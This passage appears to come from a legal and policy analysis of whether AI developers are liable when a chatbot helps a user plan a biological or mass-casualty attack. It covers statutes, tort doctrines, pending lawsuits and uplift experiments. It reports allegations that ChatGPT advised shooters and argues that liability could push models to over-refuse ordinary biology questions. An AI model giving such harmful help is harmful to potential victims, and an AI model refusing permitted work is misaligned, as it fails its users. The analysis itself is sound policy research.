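| California SB 53, in force | "materially contribute", through "expert-level assistance" | If public "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model | None in the definition |
| RAISE Act, as amended, 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | None |

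SB 1047 and the first two versions of the RAISE Act defined "critical harm". For biological weapons, SB 1047 required "mass casualties", which its definitions didn't explain, and the RAISE Act versions required at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least a billion dollars of damage. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act instead define "catastrophic risk", which must be "foreseeable and material" and concern a single incident. Their casualty threshold is lower, at more than 50 people.

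"Enabled" suggests making something possible. In the case of the two chatbots and the book, a company could argue that it enabled nothing, because the terrorist was already able to carry out the attack. "Materially contribute" fits overdetermination better, since people can contribute to something that was going to happen anyway. Neither SB 1047 nor the amended RAISE Act defines "materially", so courts would have to decide how much contribution is enough.

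SB 53 narrows the question by specifying "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a weapon. Gluck considers this a lower bar than New York's earlier requirement that the model cause or materially enable the harm. The SB 53 standard is also a better guide to what is trivial than the one-third score, because it concerns the quality of the help. Level 3 advice from a system that troubleshoots like a trained scientist would probably qualify. Suggesting a target might not, if that required no expertise. A level 5 agent that only filled in order forms would not qualify either, although it would have taken part in the attack more directly than any system that only gave advice.

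New York's clause on intervening human actors changed the most. As first introduced, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have counted a harm inflicted by another person only if the developer's activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely" for that person to inflict it. This is close to the counterfactual view, because the first chatbot might not have made the harm any easier for someone who also had a second chatbot and a book.

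The version that the legislature passed, which the New York State Senate also printed, uses the phrases "substantial factor" and "probable consequence". The first suits overdetermination better, but the second is a much harder condition to meet. A developer can foresee that somebody may attempt a biological attack without thinking that releasing a model will probably lead to one. A strict reading of "probable consequence" could therefore have excluded nearly every case of this kind.

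Neither clause survived. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). California's definition therefore entered the act with the March amendments. The amending bill, New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies the definition almost word for word, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the final act in the same terms. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

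Developers lost a defence when the amendments removed the clause, but they gained more because the amendments also removed a ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The definition now mainly determines which risks developers must plan for and disclose, and which incidents they must report. The amended act keeps a trace of the old clause, saying that nothing in the act stops a large developer from arguing that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm.

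Both current definitions also exclude harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute", but neither has a similar exclusion for harm that a model causes in combination with a person. The terrorist's free choice therefore doesn't exclude an attack from either definition, even if it matters to a criminal court.

### The dispute over the "ordinary person"

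A commenter on the LessWrong post *my takes on sb 1047* pointed out that SB 1047 exempted information only if an "ordinary person" could reasonably get it from other sources. Supporters often described the exemption more broadly, saying that the bill would not apply to public information. Under the bill's wording, a developer could still face liability for repeating public information that an ordinary person could not reasonably have obtained.

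The wording matters in biology because much of the relevant knowledge is in specialist papers. "Accessible" might mean that an ordinary person could open the paper, find it among thousands of others, or understand it. A trained terrorist who already knew the paper would gain nothing from the chatbot, but the exemption depended on whether an ordinary person could access the information. SB 1047 could therefore have covered a case that would not count under the counterfactual view.

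A commenter on another post, *guide to sb 1047*, wanted the exemption to cover anything that is public or that a human expert could obtain. He reasoned that a language model should be allowed to write computer viruses, since human experts already can, but not to design new biological viruses that no expert could. He was willing to limit the change to cyber risks if it seemed too dangerous for biology.

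SB 53 took neither route. Its exemption doesn't refer to an ordinary person and depends on whether similar text is public. Lawmakers added it late, as one of several changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The table shows how the three versions would probably treat different answers about biological weapons.

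| What the model provides | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Commenter's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text from the first page of a web search | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Text from an obscure but public specialist paper | Probably not exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| An ordered guide made from forty scattered pages | Open | Open | Probably exempt |
| Tailored advice that a human expert could give | Probably not exempt | Probably not exempt | Probably exempt |
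| A method that no human expert knows | Not exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt |

In biology, the commenter's wording would have exempted most of what SB 53 now covers. A terrorist who lacks training gains most from advice that an expert could have given him, because he has no expert to ask. SB 53 counts such advice as "expert-level assistance," but the proposal would have excluded it because an expert could have provided it.

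SB 1047 and SB 53 also differ over which alternative sources count. SB 1047 excluded only "covered" models and their derivatives, and a model generally had to cost more than $100 million to train to be covered. A developer could therefore have pointed to a smaller, cheaper chatbot that gave the same answer. SB 53 excludes every foundation model, so neither chatbot's developer can point to the other chatbot. But if the library book is public and contains substantially the same instructions, neither chatbot meets the definition.

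## The view that developers answer for foreseeable misuse

People who hold this view care about what the developer should have done, and care less about whether the terrorist also had a second chatbot or a library book. A developer knows that somebody will try to get help with a biological weapon, because it tests its own models for this. It can reduce the danger fairly cheaply by training the model to refuse and by watching for suspicious accounts, and it earns money from the release while strangers bear the risk. If it left out a precaution that a sensible company would have taken, they think it should answer for the deaths, even if the terrorist is far more to blame.

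In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, describes AI risk as a negative externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who create it. One of his examples is an AI system that helps terrorists build a bioweapon. Governments can tax carbon because each tonne does roughly the same damage, but nobody can say how much risk a single decision at an AI company adds. People can often trace a harm to a particular system afterwards, so Weil prefers to make developers pay when harm occurs.

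*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) treats developers as the "least-cost avoiders", meaning those who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The terrorist could prevent it more easily by not attacking, but the threat of a lawsuit won't deter someone who is ready to die or go to prison, and he couldn't pay damages anyway. The paper's view is convincing for refusals and account monitoring, but less so for materials, where a supplier who checks orders may prevent more harm for the same money.

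### Negligence

In a negligence suit, the victims' families would have to prove that the developer owed the victims a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the deaths. American courts are reluctant to make anyone protect strangers from criminals, but they are less reluctant when the defendant's own conduct has increased the danger.

The best-known test of carelessness comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a person is careless to leave out a precaution if

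B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution only reduces the probability, P is the size of the reduction. The formula has no term for the defendant's share of the causation, which is why it suits this view.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack would cost $10 billion and that, without safeguards, there is a 0.1% chance each year that someone carries one out with the model's help.

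| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Yearly chance of attack | Expected saving | Careless to omit? | Chance it would have stopped a given attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on weapons questions | $1 million | 0.07% | $3 million | Yes | 30% |
| Filter, plus staff who review flagged accounts | $4 million | 0.03% | $7 million | Yes | 70% |
| Refusal of all biology questions | $50 million | 0.02% | $8 million | No | 80% |

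The last column matters because the families normally have to pass the but-for test, which means showing that the missing safeguard would probably have prevented the attack. If the filter was the only safeguard that a reasonable company would have added, the developer was careless to omit it but would still win, since the filter would have stopped only three attacks in ten. The developer's duty therefore matters more than its causal share when a court decides whether it was careless, but the court then has to apply the but-for test. Courts can relax that test, as the House of Lords did for asbestos, but they seldom do.

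Identifying a safeguard the developer should have used is also difficult. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his law review article, points out that the families would have to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and that "don't build it" doesn't qualify under current law. If every AI company uses the same weak filter and nobody knows how to make a better one, a negligence claim may fail however dangerous the model is.

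### Product liability

In a product liability suit, the families would have to prove that the chatbot is a product, that it was defective, and that the defect caused the deaths. The victims need not have bought or used it. To prove a defective design, many American courts require evidence of a feasible safer design, which here would probably mean the same model with better safeguards. A claim that the developer should have shown a warning would almost certainly fail, because the terrorist intended the harm and his victims would never have seen the warning.

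OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is a product. In filings in twelve coordinated cases in San Francisco, the company calls it a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). An older decision, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), helps the company. Two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court refused to treat the ideas in the book as a product.

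The leading chatbot case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought after her son's suicide. According to Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*, Judge Anne Conway let the product claims proceed in May 2025 because they concerned features of the app, such as the lack of an age check, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. Lawyers disagree about whether she ruled that the chatbot is a product. National Law Review reports that she did, while *The Listener's First Amendment* says she treated it as one only for the purposes of the motion. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court will clarify her ruling.

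Her distinction between features and ideas fits the test case poorly. Unlike a missing age check, which is a flaw whatever the chatbot says, a missing filter for biological weapons matters only because of what the answers contain. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* reports that in June 2026 a California judge upheld a verdict against Meta and YouTube over harm to a minor, on the ground that Instagram's design had harmed the minor regardless of its content. The families of people killed with a chatbot's instructions could hardly make the same argument, because the instructions are content.

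### The EU's new directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) settles part of the argument about products by expressly including software, and its recitals mention AI systems. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers earlier products.

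Article 13 is the provision most relevant to the terrorist's free choice. Under it, a company's liability is not reduced even if a third party's act also helped cause the damage, although the company may try to recover money from that person. This is nearly the opposite of what Hart and Honoré's rule would suggest. The developer of a defective chatbot could therefore owe the full amount even if a court thought the terrorist was 99% to blame.

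The families would still have to prove the defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must take account of its reasonably foreseeable use. The recitals extend this to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator losing concentration. Mass murder falls outside that extension because it is unreasonable, even though it is foreseeable. The families might do better to argue that the developer had broken a safety requirement in another law, such as the EU's AI Act.

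The recitals also exclude information from the definition of a product, so the contents of an e-book don't count. In *VI v. KRONE* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice had already held that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because it printed harmful health advice. A chatbot is software that produces information, so national courts will have to decide whether to treat a bioweapon answer as software or as information. The directive does help claimants with evidence. Courts can order a company to disclose documents, and they can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

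### Strict liability

Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. American courts apply it to a few abnormally dangerous activities, with blasting as the standard example. The activity must be uncommon and must create a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone takes reasonable care. The families would have to show that releasing the model was such an activity and that the release caused the deaths.

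Weil thinks courts could put advanced AI in this category, at least for systems whose properties developers can't predict or control. That description is an odd fit for the test case, where the system does just what the terrorist wants. ChatGPT is also very commonly used, though only a few companies train models of that kind. On the other hand, strict liability can still apply when the harm results from a deliberate crime. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves blew up an explosives store near Anchorage, and the Supreme Court of Alaska held that storing the explosives was still grounds for strict liability. The main dispute is whether a model that answers biology questions is enough like stored explosives for the same rule to apply.

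*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers going further and making developers criminally liable without fault for systemic risks, including bioattacks. It compares them to manufacturers whose chemicals get into waterways, but concedes that researchers are already trying to close the gaps in developers' safeguards. Punishing a company for failing at something nobody can yet do is harder to justify than making it pay for the damage.

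### Weil's punitive damages

Weil's main proposal addresses harm too large for any company to pay for. In his example, releasing a system carries a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, so the expected harm is $2 billion. If the developer's assets and insurance total $50 billion (an invented figure), its expected loss is at most 0.2% of that, or $100 million. It therefore has no financial reason to spend more than $100 million on prevention. Weil argues in the magazine Noema that once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company, a larger one costs it nothing more.

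He proposes charging for the catastrophe beforehand, through punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. In the example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives and coerces people into taking a risky drug. A hundred of them each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensation would total $10 million. If the jury finds that using the system also created that 0.2% chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe, it would add $2 billion in punitive damages, or $20 million for each participant.

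Weil admits that current law doesn't allow this. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and no precedent bases them on harm that never happened. In his example, the punitive damages are also 200 times the compensatory damages, while the US Supreme Court suggested in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten times or more would be constitutional. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) doubts that such a reform could overcome these obstacles. It also argues that smaller harms linked to the uninsurable risk may be hard to find, and that damages for them would send developers a noisy signal.

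The award would be a noisy signal because it depends on a jury's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. If one jury put that chance at 0.2% and another put it at 2%, the award would rise from $2 billion to $20 billion. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on some such estimate, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. That is a fair point, but a regulator can revise a rule based on a bad estimate, while a company may not survive paying $20 billion because of one.

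The proposal suits biological misuse better than it suits many other dangers. Weil would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest precautions against the smaller harm would also reduce the larger one. Otherwise companies might prevent only the smaller harms that serve as warnings, and leave the catastrophe as likely as before. A safeguard that stops a chatbot from helping someone carry out a small poisoning would often stop it from helping with a large attack too.

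But the proposal applies only if somebody is hurt. If the terrorist's weapon mostly fails and makes five people ill, they can sue, and a jury could consider the massacre that nearly happened. If the police arrest him the night before the attack, there is usually no injured person to sue, even though the system gave the same advice. Weil also accepts that the threat of liability works poorly if developers expect few near misses, and biological attacks are extremely rare.

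### Insolvency, chilled research and open weights

Punitive damages don't help if a company's first serious accident is the catastrophe itself. Weil would therefore require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A company could not release a model unless it persuaded an insurer to cover it or its investors to put up the money. But insurers can cover only so much. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) asks whether AI companies could pay damages of about $20 billion, most of which insurers could cover. A successful biological attack could cost many times that.

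*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* makes a rival proposal, modeled on the rules for nuclear power, under which developers alone would be strictly liable for catastrophes, up to a cap. The cap keeps insurance affordable, and the argument for it is that bankruptcy limits liability anyway. Weil objects that a cap makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing disasters, since the public bears all losses above it. He adds that engineers know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to do the same for arbitrarily capable AI.

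Another worry is that strict liability would discourage useful work. Weil answers that it discourages a project only when the risks exceed the expected benefits, and that governments can subsidise research whose benefits go mostly to other people. He also argues that negligence liability only pushes companies to adopt established safety practices, while strict liability gives them a reason to invent better ones.

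This view works better for the decision to release a model than for individual answers. The Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI?* warns that developers facing broad liability will restrict what their models can output. In biology, a developer might earn only a monthly subscription from a chatbot that helps a student towards a new vaccine, but could owe billions if it helps a terrorist. It would therefore be sensible to refuse both, and a research subsidy wouldn't change that unless it somehow rewarded the answer to the student. This objection is strong for ordinary biology questions, but not for requests that are openly about a weapon.

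Liability is a greater risk for developers of open models because they can't control the copies. Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if a terrorist group built a bioweapon with a modified version of one of its open models. He doesn't think it could be liable if the same release helped Chinese companies catch up and OpenAI then hurried, leading to an accident. He suggests that governments may have to regulate open release directly. A liability rule could also stop cautious companies from releasing weights without affecting developers who are too poor to be worth suing or beyond the reach of the courts. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who gives away a model may not be liable under it.

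### Bombs, a murder manual and a social network

Courts and legislators had to deal with dangerous instructions long before chatbots, and they usually asked what the supplier knew or intended.

In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government asked a federal court to stop a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, said he had worked it out from public sources and interviews. The Atomic Energy Act allowed an injunction if the publisher had "reason to believe" that secret nuclear data would be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Judge Robert Warren granted one, finding that some of the article's concepts were not public and could help a medium-sized country build the bomb sooner. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so no appeals court ruled on it. The developer of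 a general-purpose model may well have "reason to believe" that some user will attempt harm, particularly if its own tests show that the model gives expert help. But the Act covers nuclear data, not biology, and the government sought to block publication, not to recover damages. The case is closest to level 2, since the government argued that it could restrict even public information once someone had collected it into something dangerous.

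*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) is closer to the test case because people died. James Perry, a hired killer, murdered three people in Maryland after studying *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. The victims' families sued the publisher, Paladin, for aiding and abetting. For the purposes of its motion, Paladin conceded that it had intended to help criminals and had known that they would use the book. The appeals court held that the First Amendment's protection of speech did not bar the suit, and Paladin later settled. Paladin's intent was decisive, and the judges suggested that mere foreseeability, or knowledge that someone could misuse information, might not be enough. An AI developer doesn't intend to help murderers, and its product has many lawful uses, which *Hit Man* mostly lacked.

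Congress took a similar approach in 1999. 18 U.S.C. 842(p) makes it a crime to teach someone to make or use explosives or weapons of mass destruction, including biological ones, if the teacher intends the lesson to serve a federal crime of violence or knows that the student intends to use it for one. The maximum sentence is 20 years. A developer has no such intent, and it rarely knows what a particular user is planning unless an employee has read the user's conversation.

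In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding and abetting terrorism. They alleged that the companies knew the group used their services. The US Supreme Court unanimously held that this was not enough, because the plaintiffs had not shown that the companies consciously and culpably took part in the attack. The developer of a general-purpose AI system has the same kind of general knowledge about misuse and will normally have the same defence.

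Two parts of *Taamneh* are less favorable to developers. The Court described the platforms as passive because they treated the Islamic State's posts like anyone else's. That description fits a chatbot that repeats a web page better than one that writes new advice for a terrorist's specific problem. The Court also left open the possibility that a supplier could be liable for aiding a foreseeable attack if it sold sufficiently "dangerous wares" to terrorists.

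These decisions make it difficult to treat a developer as an accomplice. Negligence doesn't require intent, only that the company should have known better. But if a chatbot's answer is protected speech, *Rice* suggests that foreseeability alone may not be enough to establish liability, and the view would lose its main legal basis in the United States.

### The suits over two mass shootings

The first real tests of this view involve guns rather than bioweapons. A gunman killed two people at Florida State University (FSU) in April 2025, and in May 2026 the family of one victim, Tiru Chabba, sued OpenAI and the accused man, who has pleaded not guilty. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT advised him on weapons and on when the campus would be busiest (Gold, 2026, *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit*). It also alleges that the conversations "would have led any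 thinking human to conclude" that he was planning to hurt people (quoted in EIN Presswire, 2026, *LAWSUIT*). The claims include negligence, product liability and negligent entrustment (giving something dangerous to a person unfit to have it). A survivor filed her own federal suit in August (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

OpenAI has said publicly that ChatGPT gave facts available across the internet, and a spokesman called it a "general-purpose tool" (WFSU, *Family of FSU shooting victim files lawsuit naming gunman and OpenAI*, 2026). In court, the company has argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*), and that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable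 For 'Third Party' Crime*, 2026). The plaintiffs amended their complaints, and in late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended complaints too (Mathur-Ashton, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 2026).

The Canadian case raises a more serious question about what the company knew. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI has confirmed that it banned an account linked to the killer in June 2025, while a second account stayed active, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*. The company didn't tell the police, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised. Families and the provincial government are suing in California. The families allege that OpenAI knew eight months beforehand that the killer was planning the attack, as CNA's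 *Family of Florida mass shooting victim sues OpenAI in US court* reports.

The families must show that this knowledge gave OpenAI a duty to act. California psychotherapists must take steps to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the court in November that it should not have to meet the standard that applies to therapists. A therapist knows a few dozen patients well, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users. The comparison becomes fairer once employees have reviewed a particular account and judged it dangerous enough to ban.

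Another California suit, *Doe v. OpenAI*, is even closer to the test case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) excerpts the complaint, which alleges that an automated system flagged a user for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and closed his account, and that an employee restored it the next day. The plaintiff is an ex-girlfriend whom he allegedly stalked. If a terrorist's account had the same history, the developer could no longer say it knew only that some users are dangerous.

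Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026 and brought a civil suit against the company and Altman in May. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he said (CampusIDNews, *OpenAI facing lawsuits following Florida State dining hall shooting*). To convict the company as an accomplice, a prosecutor would ordinarily have to prove what its staff knew or intended. Eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, but over ChatGPT's marketing, its design and the risks to vulnerable users (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*).

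### What judges have decided so far

As of early December 2026, none of the reported rulings in these cases decides whether a developer must pay for violence that a user planned with a chatbot. In the latest, on December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge chat logs, with narrow redactions that include any operational guidance on weapons, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). In April, another federal judge made a purely procedural decision to let a suit over a murder-suicide continue alongside a related state case, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In *Doe*, a state judge temporarily ordered OpenAI to suspend the user's account, apparently without addressing the company's free-speech argument, according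 to *Big Tech Takes a Surprising Stand for Free Speech* in the newsletter The Gold Report.

The main ruling on speech is still *Garcia*. Judge Conway held that the company could rely on its users' First Amendment right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that early stage that the chatbot's output is speech. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* explains that if the output is protected, most negligence claims would probably fail unless the plaintiffs could meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement to violence. A bioweapon recipe would seldom meet that test, since it explains how to kill without urging anyone to do it. The families would then have to rely on *Rice* and show intent, for which they almost certainly wouldn't have evidence. One of the FSU plaintiffs has already had to answer this defence, as Capriel (2026) reported in October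 in *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

Developers may also invoke Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects websites from liability for content that other people provide. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, explains two rulings from March 2026 that suggest the law's limits. Both concerned fraudulent investment advertisements on Meta's platforms. In *Bouck*, Meta's AI tools had allegedly written some of the text and made some of the images, and the judge refused to apply Section 230 at that stage. In *Suddeth*, the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and the same judge held that the law protected the company. The *Bouck* plaintiffs lost in June anyway, because federal securities law barred their claims.

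Not everyone expects courts to follow *Bouck*. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer quoted by Fortune (2025), predicted that courts would extend Section 230 as far as they could. If courts do follow *Bouck*, Section 230 protection would depend on who wrote the words. A chatbot that repeats a web page to the terrorist could still be covered, because somebody else supplied the text, but one that writes new advice for his particular difficulties probably could not. Level 2 would again be the hard case, since the facts might come from other people and most of the sentences from the model.

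## What experiments show about how much AI models help

A court that weighs the burden of a safeguard against the harm it prevents needs to know how much the model would have helped the terrorist, as does anyone who holds the counterfactual view. Researchers disagree about how much models help. Models now outscore expert virologists on written tests, which suggests that a novice with a chatbot can get expert advice at any time. But much laboratory skill comes from practice, so a novice with perfect instructions may still fail to carry them out.

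Real attacks are too rare to show how much AI models help, so researchers ask volunteers to write plans, answer questions or do harmless laboratory work. They usually compare volunteers who have an AI model with volunteers who have only the internet.

### Plans that nobody carried out

In one of the first tests, in 2023, Soice and colleagues asked three small groups of students without scientific training to plan a biological attack with the help of chatbots. They concluded that language models would make dangerous pathogens widely accessible. However, the test had no comparison group, and Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that it left out a critical baseline, which is what the students could have found on the internet.

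RAND, an American policy research organisation, added an internet-only baseline in 2024. It randomly assigned 45 people, with varying knowledge of biology and of language models, to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The plans written with a model did not score significantly higher. Gupta and colleagues give the p-value as 0.64, which means that if the model had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 64% of the time. The models tested dated from the summer of 2023.

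OpenAI's 2024 trial was larger, with 50 people with biology doctorates and 50 undergraduates. Some participants used GPT-4 and the internet, and the others used only the internet. This trial too found no statistically significant uplift. OpenAI cautioned that the trial tested access to information, not whether anyone could physically make a weapon. At about the same time, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model, but did not say how many people took part or whether the result was significant.

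Peppin and colleagues concluded from these studies that current language models posed no immediate risk and that the evidence did not support popular fears about AI and biology. They were right that the evidence was thin. They knew of no study linking better information to the later stages of an attack, and three of the four studies they compared had involved the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific. But the lack of a significant difference in a trial of 45 people is weak evidence of safety, and the review covers models that companies have long since replaced. Some of its authors also worked for Cohere and Mistral AI, which develop language models.

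Gupta and colleagues, many of them at Amazon, later ran a much bigger trial of planning with a pre-release model. The biology part had 139 volunteers who had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. They wrote plans for a fictional attacker with a set budget and target. One group used the model from the start, another had only a search engine, and a third wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with.

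The trial counted uplift as "material" only if the improvement was statistically significant and was at least a tenth of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans. No biology score met this standard, which would exclude a real improvement of 8% of the scale. However, the experts judged the model's instruction to be at least as good as that of an experienced teacher with a doctorate in 19% of the biology cases.

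### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The most informative experiment so far tested novices in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston who had little or no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science. The researchers gave 77 participants, chosen at random, access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked, including the AI summaries above search results.

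The models dated from mid-2025, and participants got newer ones as the companies released them. The safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, were off. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together modelled a procedure of concern. Staff set the goals but gave no instructions, and the assessors did not know who had used AI.

The main outcome that Hong and colleagues registered in advance was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI models and five without them did so.

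| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| The easiest core task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | p = 0.059 |
| The same task, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | p = 0.025 |
| A "typical" task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

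The bottom row comes from a statistical model that Hong and colleagues fitted afterwards to pool the evidence from all the tasks. They estimated a probability of about 86% that AI helped at all on a typical task. But the interval for the ratio runs from below 1, where AI makes success less likely, to above 2, where but-for causation becomes more likely than not. A fivefold effect looks very unlikely for the AI models and novices they tested.

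The AI group's advantage was clearer in partial progress. Its members were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked and finished the easiest core task about six days sooner. This matters because a terrorist doesn't have to stop after eight weeks. Someone who has got further by then may be more likely to finish eventually, though the trial could not show whether that would happen.

The trial was also too small for its main question. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but far fewer people succeeded than they expected. They calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need about 320 people in each group by the usual standard, more than four times as many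 as took part.

Participants also had a fully equipped laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one project. The results therefore don't show whether AI would help someone set up a laboratory, obtain materials or deliver a weapon. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body. Its representative sat on the trial's advisory board, but Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design.

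A smaller laboratory study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), came two months earlier. The researchers gave ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory a three-day task involving harmless bacteria. None of the ten had experience of this kind of work. All could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. An expert helped anyone who got stuck.

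| Result | With o1 | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Laboratory tests confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

If one more person in the internet group had finished, the difference after two attempts would have disappeared. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that their results are consistent with uplift but can't establish it. They argue that such studies should look for how AI helps and where it fails, instead of aiming for statistical significance. For example, when they tested a version of ChatGPT with vision and speech, its instructions repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. Such findings are useful to someone designing safeguards, but less so to someone who holds the counterfactual view and eventually needs a numerical estimate of how much AI helps.

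### Novices who outscored experts

AI made a much larger difference on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. They compared people who could use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, with people who had only the internet.

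Novices' average accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, a ratio of about three and a half. The paper's headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the Virology Capabilities Test in order to report one model's score. According to the report, the test has 279 questions on practical virology, 172 of which require images. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material, so the test measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack.

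Novices scored 5.1% on this test without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. The comparison is a little unfair to the experts, who had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The novices' scores also come from just ten people, who each answered many questions and alternated between working with and without AI. Some participants in the study had experience testing language models, which most novices lack.

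AI gave no advantage on one set of problems, where the group without it scored 58% and the group with it scored 53%. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the scientific paper that the task was based on, and they suspect that this removed the need to search the literature, where the models might have helped. If so, much of the benefit on that task would have been at level 2, finding and compiling published material. But the result is hard to interpret, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

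Other data from the study fit level 3 better. AI access added an estimated 37 percentage points to the share of answers in which someone corrected a major error, although the interval was wide (6 to 67 points). Zhang and colleagues think error correction may account for the gains better than explanations or information do.

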